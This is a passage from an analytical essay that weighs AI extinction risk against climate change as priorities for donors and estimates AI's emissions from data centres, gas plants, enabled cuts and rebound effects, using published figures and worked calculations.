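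The more serious version of her point is that scientists have measured the harm from warming, while the probabilities for AI are guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% and his admission that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". A donor may reasonably prefer a cause where she knows roughly what her money will achieve. But that preference would have put climate change near the bottom of the list in 1980, when Exxon's scientists were already warning about it and nobody could yet point to its victims.

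Some harm from AI is already happening too. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 reporting that the Israeli military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The magazine argues that fear of machines disobeying people distracts from the harm machines already do when they obey. The reported use of Lavender is a good reason to regulate military AI, but it is little evidence about the chance of extinction, and research on keeping AI systems obedient would not have helped the people on those lists.

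### Those who did least suffer most

According to the IPCC, the least developed countries produced less than 0.4% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. Many of the people most exposed to extreme heat, drought and rising seas live in those countries. Torres mentions South Asians who face lethal heat and the 18 million people in Bangladesh whom flooding and other damage may displace by 2050. Crary adds that long histories of injustice made many of these groups vulnerable, and she sees a racist strain in a theory that treats their losses as less urgent.

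Crary's evidence includes a passage from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. He argued that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate more and so affect the future more. Beckstead later added a note saying that he does not consider lives in rich countries intrinsically more valuable, and that public health should usually put the worse-off first. Crary replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning. The passage shows how concern for the far future can conflict with fairness today, but it has little to do with ranking AI first, because extinction would kill rich and poor alike.

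The stronger argument from justice is about what people owe to those they harm. If a factory poisons a village's well, its owner cannot make up for it by giving the money to a better charity elsewhere. Countries that grew rich by burning fossil fuels similarly owe something to the people whom warming harms, even if spending on AI safety would save more lives per dollar. According to Crary, MacAskill calls the potential damage to poorer farming countries in the tropics a "colossal injustice" but leaves open how to respond to it.

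This is a good reason for governments to keep their promises of climate finance before spending on anything else, and those promises are vulnerable while aid is falling. It constrains a donor less if she has already paid her share or never owed much. Justice also gives people a reason to worry about AI. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who have no say and will receive little of the profit. A farmer in Chad, for example, did almost nothing to cause either this danger or global warming.

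### Who gets to set the ranking

Crary writes that longtermist organisations decide what counts as good and use their wealth to shape public life without answering to the public. Tax exemptions for large charities make this worse by removing money that voters could otherwise have controlled through public budgets. She has since turned to the technology industry, pressing the charge in an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026).

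The funding of AI safety supports her concern. In 2025 nearly three-quarters of donations to the field came from Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from one couple. Large foundations also dominate climate philanthropy. But climate policy has a public process in which nearly 200 governments negotiate and small island states can speak for themselves, and no comparable process produced the ranking that puts AI first.

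Dependence on a few funders may also discourage criticism. Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects, under pressure from longtermists, after Torres published a short critique. Cremer and Kemp said that some people in the field had discouraged them from publishing their own critique. These are the critics' own accounts, but researchers who depend on a few funders have an obvious reason to be careful.

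An unfair process can still reach the right answer, so this objection cannot show that the ranking is wrong. But an unfair process does make mistakes more likely, since people with similar backgrounds and assumptions tend to overlook the same things. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, finds it peculiar that people alarmed about the climate and people alarmed about AI hardly interact. He suspects that this separation has allowed the public to see worry about the climate as left of centre and worry about AI as right-wing and libertarian. If the two groups do hardly interact, each rarely hears the best objections to its own priorities.

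The public would not necessarily put climate first. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Respondents did not have to choose between the two problems, but the result shows that worry about AI has spread well beyond philosophers.

### Counting only people now alive

The charge of longtermism would matter much less if AI risk ranked above climate change even for someone who gives no weight to people who do not yet exist. One rough test is to compare the deaths expected from each this century.

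In 2014, the World Health Organization estimated that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. That figure leaves out war and economic damage. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) gives estimates of 9 million and 83 million extra deaths from heat by 2100. On current policies, the toll should lie between the two, probably nearer the lower figure.

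If AI killed everyone now alive, about 8.2 billion people would die. The chance of extinction at which AI and climate cause equal expected deaths is therefore

break-even chance = climate deaths ÷ people alive = 83 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1%

The chance has to cover the same period as the climate deaths, from now until 2100. A 10% chance means 820 million expected deaths, ten times the climate toll, and a 0.1% chance means 8.2 million, a tenth of it. Other estimates of the climate toll move the break-even point:

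| Climate deaths by 2100 | Basis | Break-even chance of AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | Bressler, heat deaths with 2.4 °C of warming | 0.1% |
| 18.5 million | WHO's yearly figure, continued until 2100 | 0.2% |
| 83 million | Bressler, heat deaths with 4.1 °C of warming | 1% |
| 1 billion | The toll that 80,000 Hours thinks even the worst 1% of scenarios are extremely unlikely to exceed | 12% |

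Anyone who accepts Hinton's 10 to 20% can therefore put AI first on expected deaths without longtermism, unless they expect climate change to kill about a billion people or more. Longtermism matters most to people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, such as Maria, the invented sceptic who put the risk at 0.1%. She would find the two problems about equal on Bressler's lower estimate and climate far ahead on his higher one. She might still put AI first if she counted 100 trillion future people, because the AI risk needed to match 83 million climate deaths would then fall from 1% to less than one in a million.

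Counting all deaths equally favours climate in one respect, because heat mostly kills old people, who might have had ten years left, while the average person alive today has roughly 40. If those figures are about right, counting years of life lost instead of deaths lowers the 1% break-even to about 0.25%. Child deaths from hunger and malaria would raise it again.

Timing also matters if we count only people now alive. An AI catastrophe in 2030 would kill nearly all of them, but by 2090 most will already have died. Many of the victims of heat in 2090 are alive now, because people old enough to be vulnerable then are children or young adults today. The restriction therefore helps the case for putting AI first only if the danger is fairly close, as most people who give high probabilities of catastrophe believe.

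Death counts also leave out much of the harm that warming does. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, notes that death rates in the United States fell during the worst years of the Great Depression, from 1930 to 1933, although hunger, unemployment and homelessness were widespread. He uses the example to warn climate campaigners against arguing that billions will die. The same problem affects this calculation, which doesn't count a family that loses its farm and moves to a slum, or the death of coral reefs and other species.

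However, the calculation leaves out every AI disaster that falls short of extinction. A 5% chance that someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people would add 5 million expected deaths. Lost jobs, mass surveillance and a permanent dictatorship would not appear in a count of deaths.

The most important omission is how many of these deaths extra money could prevent. Bressler estimated that, on the path to 4.1 °C, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide causes one extra death this century. If a good climate charity prevents emissions at $10 a tonne, a $10 million gift prevents a million tonnes and about 225 deaths, or fewer on a cooler path. If AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the same gift to AI safety would have to remove about one part in 360,000 of that risk to prevent as many expected deaths, or one part in 36,000 if the chance is 0.1%. Nobody knows whether a typical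 grant achieves either reduction. At the $3,000 per child's life that Todd found in 2009, $10 million given to a good health charity would save more than 3,000 lives, so a donor who counts only people now alive may reasonably decide to fund neither cause.

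## Emissions from AI's electricity use

Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that the rush to build AI adds to emissions. This is mainly because data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, use a great deal of electricity, much of it from coal and gas. The global total is still small, with all the world's data centres, which mostly do work other than AI, accounting for about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Their effect on some countries and power grids is far larger.

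### Counting the carbon

The basic calculation is

emissions = *E* × *I* + *M*

*E* is the electricity used, *I* is its carbon intensity (the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity), and *M* is the emissions from making the chips and constructing the buildings. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025. At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the world average, this electricity use emitted 190 million tonnes. The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives a similar figure, based on an earlier year's electricity use, of 180 million tonnes out of 35 billion from all fuel burning. That figure leaves out backup generators and manufacturing.

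The estimate depends heavily on whether *I* is the grid's average or marginal intensity. Average intensity covers all the plants that supply the grid, while marginal intensity covers only those that run because of the extra demand. If a new data centre keeps an old coal plant open, its marginal emissions are much higher than an estimate based on average intensity, even on a grid that is mostly wind and nuclear.

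Companies also choose between two ways of reporting. *Location-based* accounts use the average emissions intensity of the local grid. *Market-based* accounts credit the company for clean electricity it has bought under contract, wherever and whenever the wind or solar farm produced it. The table compares the two methods for an invented company that uses 10 TWh a year on a grid averaging 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour and has contracts with wind and solar farms for 9 TWh.

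| Method | Calculation | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 10 TWh × 0.4 | 4 |
| Location-based, counting only AI at a fifth of the work | 2 TWh × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Market-based | 1 TWh × 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Marginal, if a coal plant meets the demand | 10 TWh × 1.0 | 10 |
| Marginal, if an efficient gas plant meets it | 10 TWh × 0.37 | 3.7 |

The market-based figure is roughly accurate if the wind and solar farms would not have been built without the company's contracts. If they would have been built anyway, the contracts lower the company's reported emissions but not actual emissions. Timing also matters, because solar power bought at noon does not run a server at midnight. Some companies are therefore starting to match their purchases to their use hour by hour. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that matching up to 80% of hours with wind, solar and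 batteries costs about the same as matching annual totals. Matching a much larger share costs more.

For its 2023 financial year, Microsoft reported emissions from purchased electricity of about 8 million tonnes by the location-based method and about 0.4 million by the market-based method, which takes into account a company's purchases of clean power. Its suppliers and the use of its products accounted for more than 16 million tonnes, and the company attributed the recent growth in these indirect emissions mostly to building and equipping data centres. They made up over 96% of its footprint by the market-based method, but only about two-thirds by the location-based method.

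### How much of the electricity is AI's

Estimates of total data-centre electricity agree fairly well. Estimates of AI's share vary more.

| Estimate | All data centres, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI's part, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 465 TWh |
| UN University, June 2026 | 448 TWh | 945 TWh | about 380 TWh |
| IEA, November 2026 | – | 1,000 TWh | about 500 TWh |

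Data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. Sites designed for AI account for about three-quarters of the growth expected in the IEA's newest projection, which comes from its annual *World Energy Outlook* and is summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, the UN University's figure of 945 TWh would be almost 3% of the world's electricity. That is the share for all data centres, but some coverage attributed it to AI alone, as in the title of Turnbull-McRae's *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world’s electricity* (2026). The UN University researchers put AI at about a fifth of data-centre electricity in 2025 and 40% in 2030, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh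 in 2030, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. AI's share of that would be about 1.1% on the UN University's numbers and 1.4 to 1.5% on the IEA's.

Part of that gap comes from definitions. The IEA counts whole sites filled with specialised AI chips, some of which also do other work, and misses AI that runs in ordinary data centres. Poor data adds to the uncertainty. Companies disclose so little that the IEA works mainly from server shipments, and it had to infer Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures. In 2025 the IEA had already projected 945 TWh for 2030, so the UN University probably reused that number, which makes their close agreement weaker evidence.

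AI's total electricity use is hard to estimate from energy per task because tasks vary too much. UNRIC reports an estimate that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answers 2.5 billion prompts a day and uses about 383 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.4 watt-hours per prompt. The annual figure is less than 0.1% of all data-centre electricity, so ordinary chatbot questions account for very little of AI's electricity use. According to the IEA, generating video or running agents that work through many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

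Forecasts of emissions differ more than forecasts of electricity use. For 2030, the UN University forecasts emissions of 399 million tonnes from all data centres, or 0.42 kg per kilowatt-hour, about the same intensity as today. The IEA expects cleaner power, with renewables supplying about 360 TWh of the electricity generated for data centres in 2030, gas 340 TWh and nuclear 120 TWh. Coal would supply about a fifth of the total of just over 1,000 TWh. At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour for gas and 0.95 kg for coal, that mix would emit roughly 330 million tonnes, more than half of it from coal. This estimate fits the November projection, reported in Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, that emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 while electricity use doubles.

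### A thousandth of a degree

The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Ten years of data-centre emissions at 0.3 billion tonnes a year would therefore add

0.45 °C × (3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.001 °C

The likely range of warming is 0.0008 to 0.0019 °C. Three billion tonnes is about four weeks of the world's current emissions, and AI would cause less than half of it. Even if manufacturing doubled the total, the warming would still be under 0.003 °C, far too little to detect.

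The IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035. If they stayed at that level from now until 2100, they would add only about 0.012 °C of warming. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* projects about 2.5 °C of warming by 2100 in one scenario and 2.9 °C in another that assumes only the policies in force by August 2026, according to Down To Earth's *COP31*. The 0.4 °C difference between these two sets of government policies is more than 30 times the warming from data centres. IEA authors writing for the Italian energy site RiEnergia concluded that concerns about AI supercharging climate change "appear overstated", and these figures support that conclusion.

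A tiny rise in temperature can still do a lot of harm, because it affects everyone. At Bressler's rate for the path to 4.1 °C, 3 billion tonnes would cause about 680,000 deaths this century. The toll would be lower on a cooler path, but still serious. But data centres are a small part of the problem, and at the same rate, each year of the world's emissions would cause about 9 million deaths.

The percentage can also make these emissions seem less important than they are. Almost any industry looks minor as a share of the world total, and governments cannot reach net zero by exempting everyone who emits less than 1%. The IEA expects emissions to rise by 2030 in only a few sectors, including data centres, road transport and aviation. In its highest scenario, data centres produce 1.4% of emissions from burning fuel by then, and their emissions grow more than any other sector's.

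The generous assumption tested against Ord's figure was a one-tenth increase in the existential risk from warming. To cause that increase, data centres would have to emit about 4 billion tonnes a year, 20 times what they emit now.

### Gas plants and crowded grids

Data centres cluster in a few places, where they can use a large share of the electricity. In Ireland they used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, and UNRIC reports that the grid operator has paused new data-centre approvals around Dublin until 2028. A country in that position has to build clean power much faster just to stop its emissions from rising.

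In the United States, data centres will account for about half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, according to an IEA analysis reported in Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). US electricity demand is set to grow by 2% a year, twice the pace of the previous decade. Worldwide, data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth, well behind industry, cooling and electric vehicles combined.

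The extra demand is already affecting fossil fuel use. American coal use rose in 2025, and Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) attributed the rise to higher gas prices and to the Trump administration's push to delay coal plant closures, which the administration justified by data-centre demand. This is an example of the marginal effect in the table, although gas prices and politics would probably have kept some of those plants open anyway. According to Mint, the IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, coal about half in China, and renewables nearly 70% in the European Union. The same AI model can therefore cause very different emissions depending on where it runs.

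Many American developers plan to build their own gas plants because a grid connection can take years. The IEA found over 100 gigawatts (GW) of gas capacity planned worldwide to supply data centres on site, nearly all of it in the United States. (One GW is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) By August 2026, plans for new American gas plants linked to data centres had reached about 180 GW, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union, according to UA.News' *Data center emissions to rise by 70% by 2030*. The 180 GW figure may include plants that would also feed the grid.

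If developers built all 180 GW and ran the plants 60% of the time, they would generate about 950 TWh a year and emit about 380 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. American power plants now emit around 1.4 billion tonnes a year, so this would add about a quarter, assuming the new plants replaced nothing dirtier. Over 30 years the new plants would emit about 11 billion tonnes, enough to warm the planet by about 0.005 °C. Building them would therefore undermine any American plan to clean up its power supply but have little effect on global temperature. Methane leaking from gas wells and pipelines would add somewhat to both American emissions and global warming.

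Most of these plants will probably never be built. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 planned on-site plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of that capacity, the ground was being prepared for 10%, and structures were visible for 11%. About 5% was finished, the same as a year before. Gas turbines are scarce. Waiting times run to five years or more, and the leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year for the whole world.

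On-site power is also expensive because turbines break down and need maintenance, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of them to be as reliable as the grid. The IEA therefore expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 GW of demand. Meeting 20 GW of demand would emit about 60 million tonnes a year if the data centres ran at 70% of capacity and the turbines were 40% efficient.

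Some developers see on-site gas as a stopgap. The operator of the largest site to have relied on it so far, in Tennessee, ran more than 400 megawatts of turbines, then scaled them down after getting a 150-megawatt grid connection. If others do the same, the lasting damage will be smaller than the plans imply. The risk is greater with large plants that utilities build to serve expected data-centre demand, because a gas plant can run for 30 years or more, while an AI chip is out of date within about five. If the demand never arrives, the utility will still have a reason to run the plant, because it has to pay off the cost of building it.

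Data centres caused only part of the rush for gas. Companies outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the world's turbine orders in 2025, mostly for other reasons. Of the 54 GW ordered in the United States, the IEA could trace only about 10% directly to data centres, though another 24 GW went to states where data-centre demand is high or growing fast.

Technology companies also signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, and they have deals for up to 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, the first of which should start operating around 2030. These contracts could lower the cost of new technologies for everyone else, a benefit that does not appear in any company's emissions accounts. However, the reactor deals don't offset emissions from gas burned this year.

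### How much growth would change the answer

If an extra 0.1 °C of warming by 2100 is enough to matter for global climate policy, data centres would have to emit about 220 billion tonnes of CO2 by then to reach that threshold, an average of 3 billion a year. At the carbon intensity of electricity the IEA expects for 2030, that means using about 9,000 TWh a year, which is nearly a third of the electricity the world uses today and nine times what data centres are projected to use in 2030.

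Data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and at that rate it would reach 9,000 TWh in about 2044. The AI-focused part grew by 50%, and at that rate it alone would reach 9,000 TWh by about 2035. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, but total energy use has still risen because people have found so many new uses for AI.

Sustaining either rate would require far more chips. Using 9,000 TWh a year means drawing about 1,000 GW continuously. If servers last five years, manufacturers would have to ship at least 200 GW of them a year, about ten times what the IEA expects in 2030. The memory shortage could last until late 2027, and local opposition has already stopped or delayed some projects. For these reasons, the IEA thinks very fast growth has become less likely before 2030, though it thinks a surprise is more possible afterwards.

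An intelligence explosion could produce that surprise if AI systems learned to design chips, factories and power plants much faster than people do. AI might then become a major source of emissions just when the danger from AI itself was greatest. The climate damage would still depend on how the power was generated. Generating 9,000 TWh a year at a tenth of today's carbon intensity would emit less than 0.4 billion tonnes annually.

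AI could also raise emissions by making economies grow faster, even if no more data centres are built than the IEA expects. The IEA estimates that this extra growth would raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. If emissions from fuel rose in proportion, they would increase by 0.35 to 1.4 billion tonnes a year, between one and four times what data centres would emit. The real increase would probably be smaller, because much of the growth would be in service industries in rich countries, and the IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter far more than the growth.

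## Emissions cuts from AI, and the net balance

People use AI to run power grids, heat buildings, design batteries and find oil, and together these uses could change emissions by several times as much as data centres do. It is much less certain whether they will raise or lower emissions. Some economists and technology companies expect savings of billions of tonnes a year, but the evidence from working projects is mostly local and often doesn't include emissions measurements.

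### What counts as a cut

*Enabled reductions* are emissions cuts elsewhere in the economy that using AI makes possible:

enabled reduction = emissions without AI − emissions with AI

Only one of these two quantities can be observed. The other, the *counterfactual*, is an estimate of what people would have done without the technology, and the size of a claimed cut often depends mostly on it.

Google offers a mapping tool that uses AI to estimate how much solar power a roof could produce. In its 2025 environmental report, Google credited the tool with helping partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times the 1,000 tonnes from running it. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the climate and energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) found in the report's footnotes that the 6 million tonnes were all the emissions that the solar panels avoided. This assumes that none of the customers would have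 bought panels without the tool. If the tool persuaded a hypothetical 2% of them, it avoided 120,000 tonnes, which is a fiftieth of the published figure but still 120 times what the tool emitted.

### What people have measured so far

Better forecasts of wind and sunshine let grid operators keep fewer fossil fuel plants on standby and waste less renewable power. In Chile, an AI model has forecast wind up to 15% more accurately than the previous industry standard, and the IEA reports that operators now discard less wind power as a result. The IEA gives no figure for the emissions saved, which would depend on which power plants ran less.

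The evidence is better for buildings, because engineers can measure energy use with the AI on and off. In 2022, researchers at Google and DeepMind reported trials of an AI system that controlled the cooling equipment at two commercial sites, saving about 9% of the energy at one and 13% at the other. This is close to the IEA's estimate of about 10% for heating and cooling in buildings that already have management systems. A much larger European project, covering 250,000 buildings in eight countries, can reduce demand by 2 GW when the grid is under strain, but it does this partly by moving electricity use to other hours, so it may not save much energy. In heavy industry, the IEA thinks existing AI tools could cut energy costs by 3 to 10%.

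AI can also speed up the search for new materials. AI at an American laboratory predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation method, and one candidate might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%. This has not cut any emissions yet, because a company would first have to show that the material lasts, then build a factory, then sell batteries that replace petrol or gas.

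Oil and gas wells leak methane, which warms the planet about 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 20 years. The UN Environment Programme's system for finding large leaks in satellite images detected 457 of them in 22 countries in its first six months, according to a 2024 paper by its developers. Of these, 62 had led to formal warnings to governments or companies. A leak of one tonne an hour that runs for a year does about as much long-term damage as 260,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so even a few repairs would do a lot of good. But operators may ignore the warnings and leave the leaks unrepaired.

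### Two large estimates

The best-known optimistic estimate comes from Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. The estimate covers only three sectors, which produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases.

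| Sector | How AI would cut emissions | Cut in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Better forecasting and grid management raise wind and solar output | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | AI helps to make substitutes tastier and, in the higher case, as cheap as the originals | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared journeys and cheaper electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

They assumed that new products spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They rated each product's price, appeal and ease of access on a five-step colour scale, and matched every combination of ratings to a market share. They then estimated how much AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and read the new market share off the curve. The curves are based on the history of similar technologies, but the estimates of AI's effect on the ratings are based on judgement.

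Two assumptions produce most of the result. The power estimate assumes that AI can raise the output of wind and solar plants of a given size by up to 20%. Better forecasting doesn't increase the wind or sunlight a plant receives, and most grids now discard less than a tenth of their wind and solar power, although that share may grow as they add more. Stern and colleagues also cite DeepMind's finding that AI made wind power 20% more valuable, but that figure refers to the power's monetary value, not the amount generated. If the gain in output were 5%, the emissions cut from power would shrink to about 0.45 billion tonnes and the low estimate to about 1.9 billion. The high estimate requires meat and dairy substitutes to reach 27 to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14% without AI, which seems very unlikely within nine years.

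Stern and colleagues were cautious in comparing the savings with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions from data centres, since the IEA expects 0.35 to 0.5 billion in 2035. But they left out any increase in emissions that AI causes elsewhere. Their data are not public and are held by Systemiq, the consultancy where several of the researchers work, so outsiders cannot easily check the ratings.

The IEA's estimate is lower. It calculates that widely adopting existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings would cut emissions in 2035 by 1.4 billion tonnes, three to four times what data centres would emit. According to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), the agency put the potential cut at around 5% of energy-related emissions that year. The IEA scaled up the results of individual projects, such as savings of 5 to 10% from better routes and driving, and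 left out future breakthroughs.

This estimate assumes wide adoption, but the IEA sees "no momentum" towards it and warns that the effect could be marginal. Energy companies told the agency that the biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart. Many utilities earn a regulated return on the equipment they build, so they profit more from a new power line than from software that makes it unnecessary. The two estimates barely overlap, so neither confirms the other. Stern and colleagues left out factories and buildings, while the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes leaves out farming and power generation.

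### Joshi's count of 154 claims

Joshi studied the evidence behind such claims for a group of environmental organisations that includes Friends of the Earth US. In September and October 2025 he searched for prominent documents asserting that AI benefits the climate and chose eight: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, the article by Stern and colleagues, four documents from Microsoft or its staff, and one from Google. He identified 154 claims in them that an AI application would cut emissions, and recorded the type of AI and the best evidence cited for each. The best evidence was published academic research for 26% of the claims, corporate publications for 29%, and news media, NGOs, institutions or unpublished papers for 8%. The other 36% cited no evidence.

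He also traced a claim that Google had repeated for years, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. It came from a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated from its "experience with clients". Stern and colleagues, who are far more optimistic than Joshi, also criticise Google and BCG's estimate because it was not peer reviewed and its method was not fully disclosed.

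The percentages come from eight documents, half of them from one company, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Joshi gave every claim equal weight, so a small fuel saving on cruise ships counts as much as a plan to reorganise a power grid. He left out a well-known 2019 academic survey of machine learning for the climate because it did not claim a net benefit, and including it would probably have raised the 26%. Claims without citations may also be true. According to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*, the companies defended their methodology.

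More importantly, he classed 150 of the 154 claims as being about "traditional" AI, such as forecasting and image recognition, and only four as being about general chatbots like ChatGPT. The 150 include 17 claims whose type was unclear, but the rest still make up 86% of the total. In one set of scenarios he cites, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. Most of the benefits therefore do not depend on most of the new data centres, and a company can't fairly use those benefits to offset the data centres' emissions.

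Specialised and general-purpose AI are not completely separate. The IEA agrees that specialised models use far less energy than the largest general ones, but notes that techniques developed for chatbots have improved predictions of how new materials will behave. Grid operators and scientists are also starting to use chatbots in their own work. Joshi's documents date from 2023 to 2025, so a new count might include more claims about general-purpose systems.

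Joshi goes too far when he concludes that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis". He counted written examples and did not examine the models behind the large estimates. He also describes Stern and colleagues' result as a 36% reduction in global emissions, but they estimated that, in three sectors, AI could close 36% of the gap between business as usual and an ambitious climate path.

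### More oil and more driving

AI also helps companies produce fossil fuels. The IEA (2025) lists exploration and production among the activities that AI is already helping energy companies improve. In 2019 ExxonMobil announced that a Microsoft system of sensors, cloud computing and machine learning could raise its output in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, by up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025. Burning that much would emit up to 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than the cut Google claimed for rooftop solar.

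The ExxonMobil figure also needs to be compared with what would have happened without AI. Some of the extra oil would replace oil from other producers, and the company might have found another way to raise output. Nobody has a good estimate of the worldwide effect. Burning oil and gas emits roughly 20 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so if AI raised total oil and gas consumption by 1%, it would add 0.2 billion tonnes, more than half of the emissions the IEA expects from data centres in 2035.

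Savings can also lead people to use more. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) describes this *rebound effect*: when something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it. If *r* is the share of the saving that extra use cancels, then

net saving = gross saving × (1 − *r*)

When *r* exceeds 1, greater efficiency raises total energy use, which is known as Jevons' paradox. A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and his colleagues concluded that rebound across the whole economy may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency. Rebound is hard to measure in data centres, for example, because their energy use grew by only 20 to 70% while their workload grew by 340%, but nobody knows how much of the extra work was due to cheaper computing.

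Self-driving cars are the IEA's main example. They make long journeys less tiresome and may attract passengers from buses and trains. Light vehicles emitted 3.2 billion tonnes in 2023. At that level, an increase in driving of less than a fifth would cancel the saving that Stern and colleagues expect from AI in this sector. As more cars become electric, cancelling it would take a larger increase.

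### Adding up the effects

The IEA declines to combine its estimates into a single figure for AI because it trusts some much more than others. It bases its data centre forecast on server shipments, its savings estimate on a few projects scaled up to whole industries, and its growth estimate on uncertain economic models. This is a good reason to distrust a precise total, but a rough total still helps show which assumptions matter.

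The table below gives the effect on emissions in 2035, in billion tonnes a year. For economic growth, it uses the IEA's detailed range of 0.9 to 2.6% for the rise in energy demand, instead of the rounder 1 to 4% in the agency's summary. The oil and gas figures are illustrative.

| Effect | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.5 |
| Faster economic growth | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
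| More oil and gas | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Enabled reductions | −5.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Rebound | 0 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| **Net effect** | **−4.15** | **+0.7** | **+1.55** |

The low case uses Stern and colleagues' highest estimate and assumes no rebound. It also assumes strong economic growth, since AI that transformed farming and power would probably transform much else. The middle case assumes the world achieves half of the IEA's potential savings and rebound cancels half of the savings achieved. The high case assumes AI spreads through offices, where it mostly raises output, but barely reaches factories and grids.

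In the middle case, AI would have to enable cuts of 2.1 billion tonnes to break even, one and a half times what the IEA expects from wide adoption. AI therefore seems more likely to raise emissions slightly than to lower them, unless governments speed up the spread of useful applications. A large benefit is possible, as in the low case, but only if nearly everything goes well.

None of these outcomes would change global warming much. If each net effect continued from 2035 to 2100 and all the gases behaved like carbon dioxide, the low case would prevent about 0.12 °C of warming. The middle case would add 0.02 °C and the high case about 0.05 °C.

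*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models the economy and the climate together and reaches a much worse result for the end of the century. It concludes that AI raises emissions unless governments adopt stricter climate policies. In one version, AI's effect on the wider economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes a year by 2100 and computing adds another 9.9 billion. In another, computing alone adds 40.4 billion, about as much as the whole world emits now.

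These figures look too high. At today's carbon intensity, emitting 40 billion tonnes would mean generating about 100,000 TWh of electricity, three times what the world now uses. Companies that needed so much power would have strong reasons to find cheaper and cleaner sources, and the model leaves out the details of how companies produce AI. The model is still a useful warning against looking only as far as 2035, because the effect of faster growth accumulates for decades.

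### Whether far more capable AI would solve climate change

The estimates so far concern AI much like today's, but some people expect much more from future systems. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that achievements such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. Stern (2024) wrote more cautiously that AI could give the world "a chance to stay within 1.5℃", in *Green and intelligent*, a guest essay on Google's website with the same title as the later article. Joshi lists the claim that superintelligent AI will find a solution to climate change among the industry's empty promises, but it deserves a closer look because the world does need better technology.

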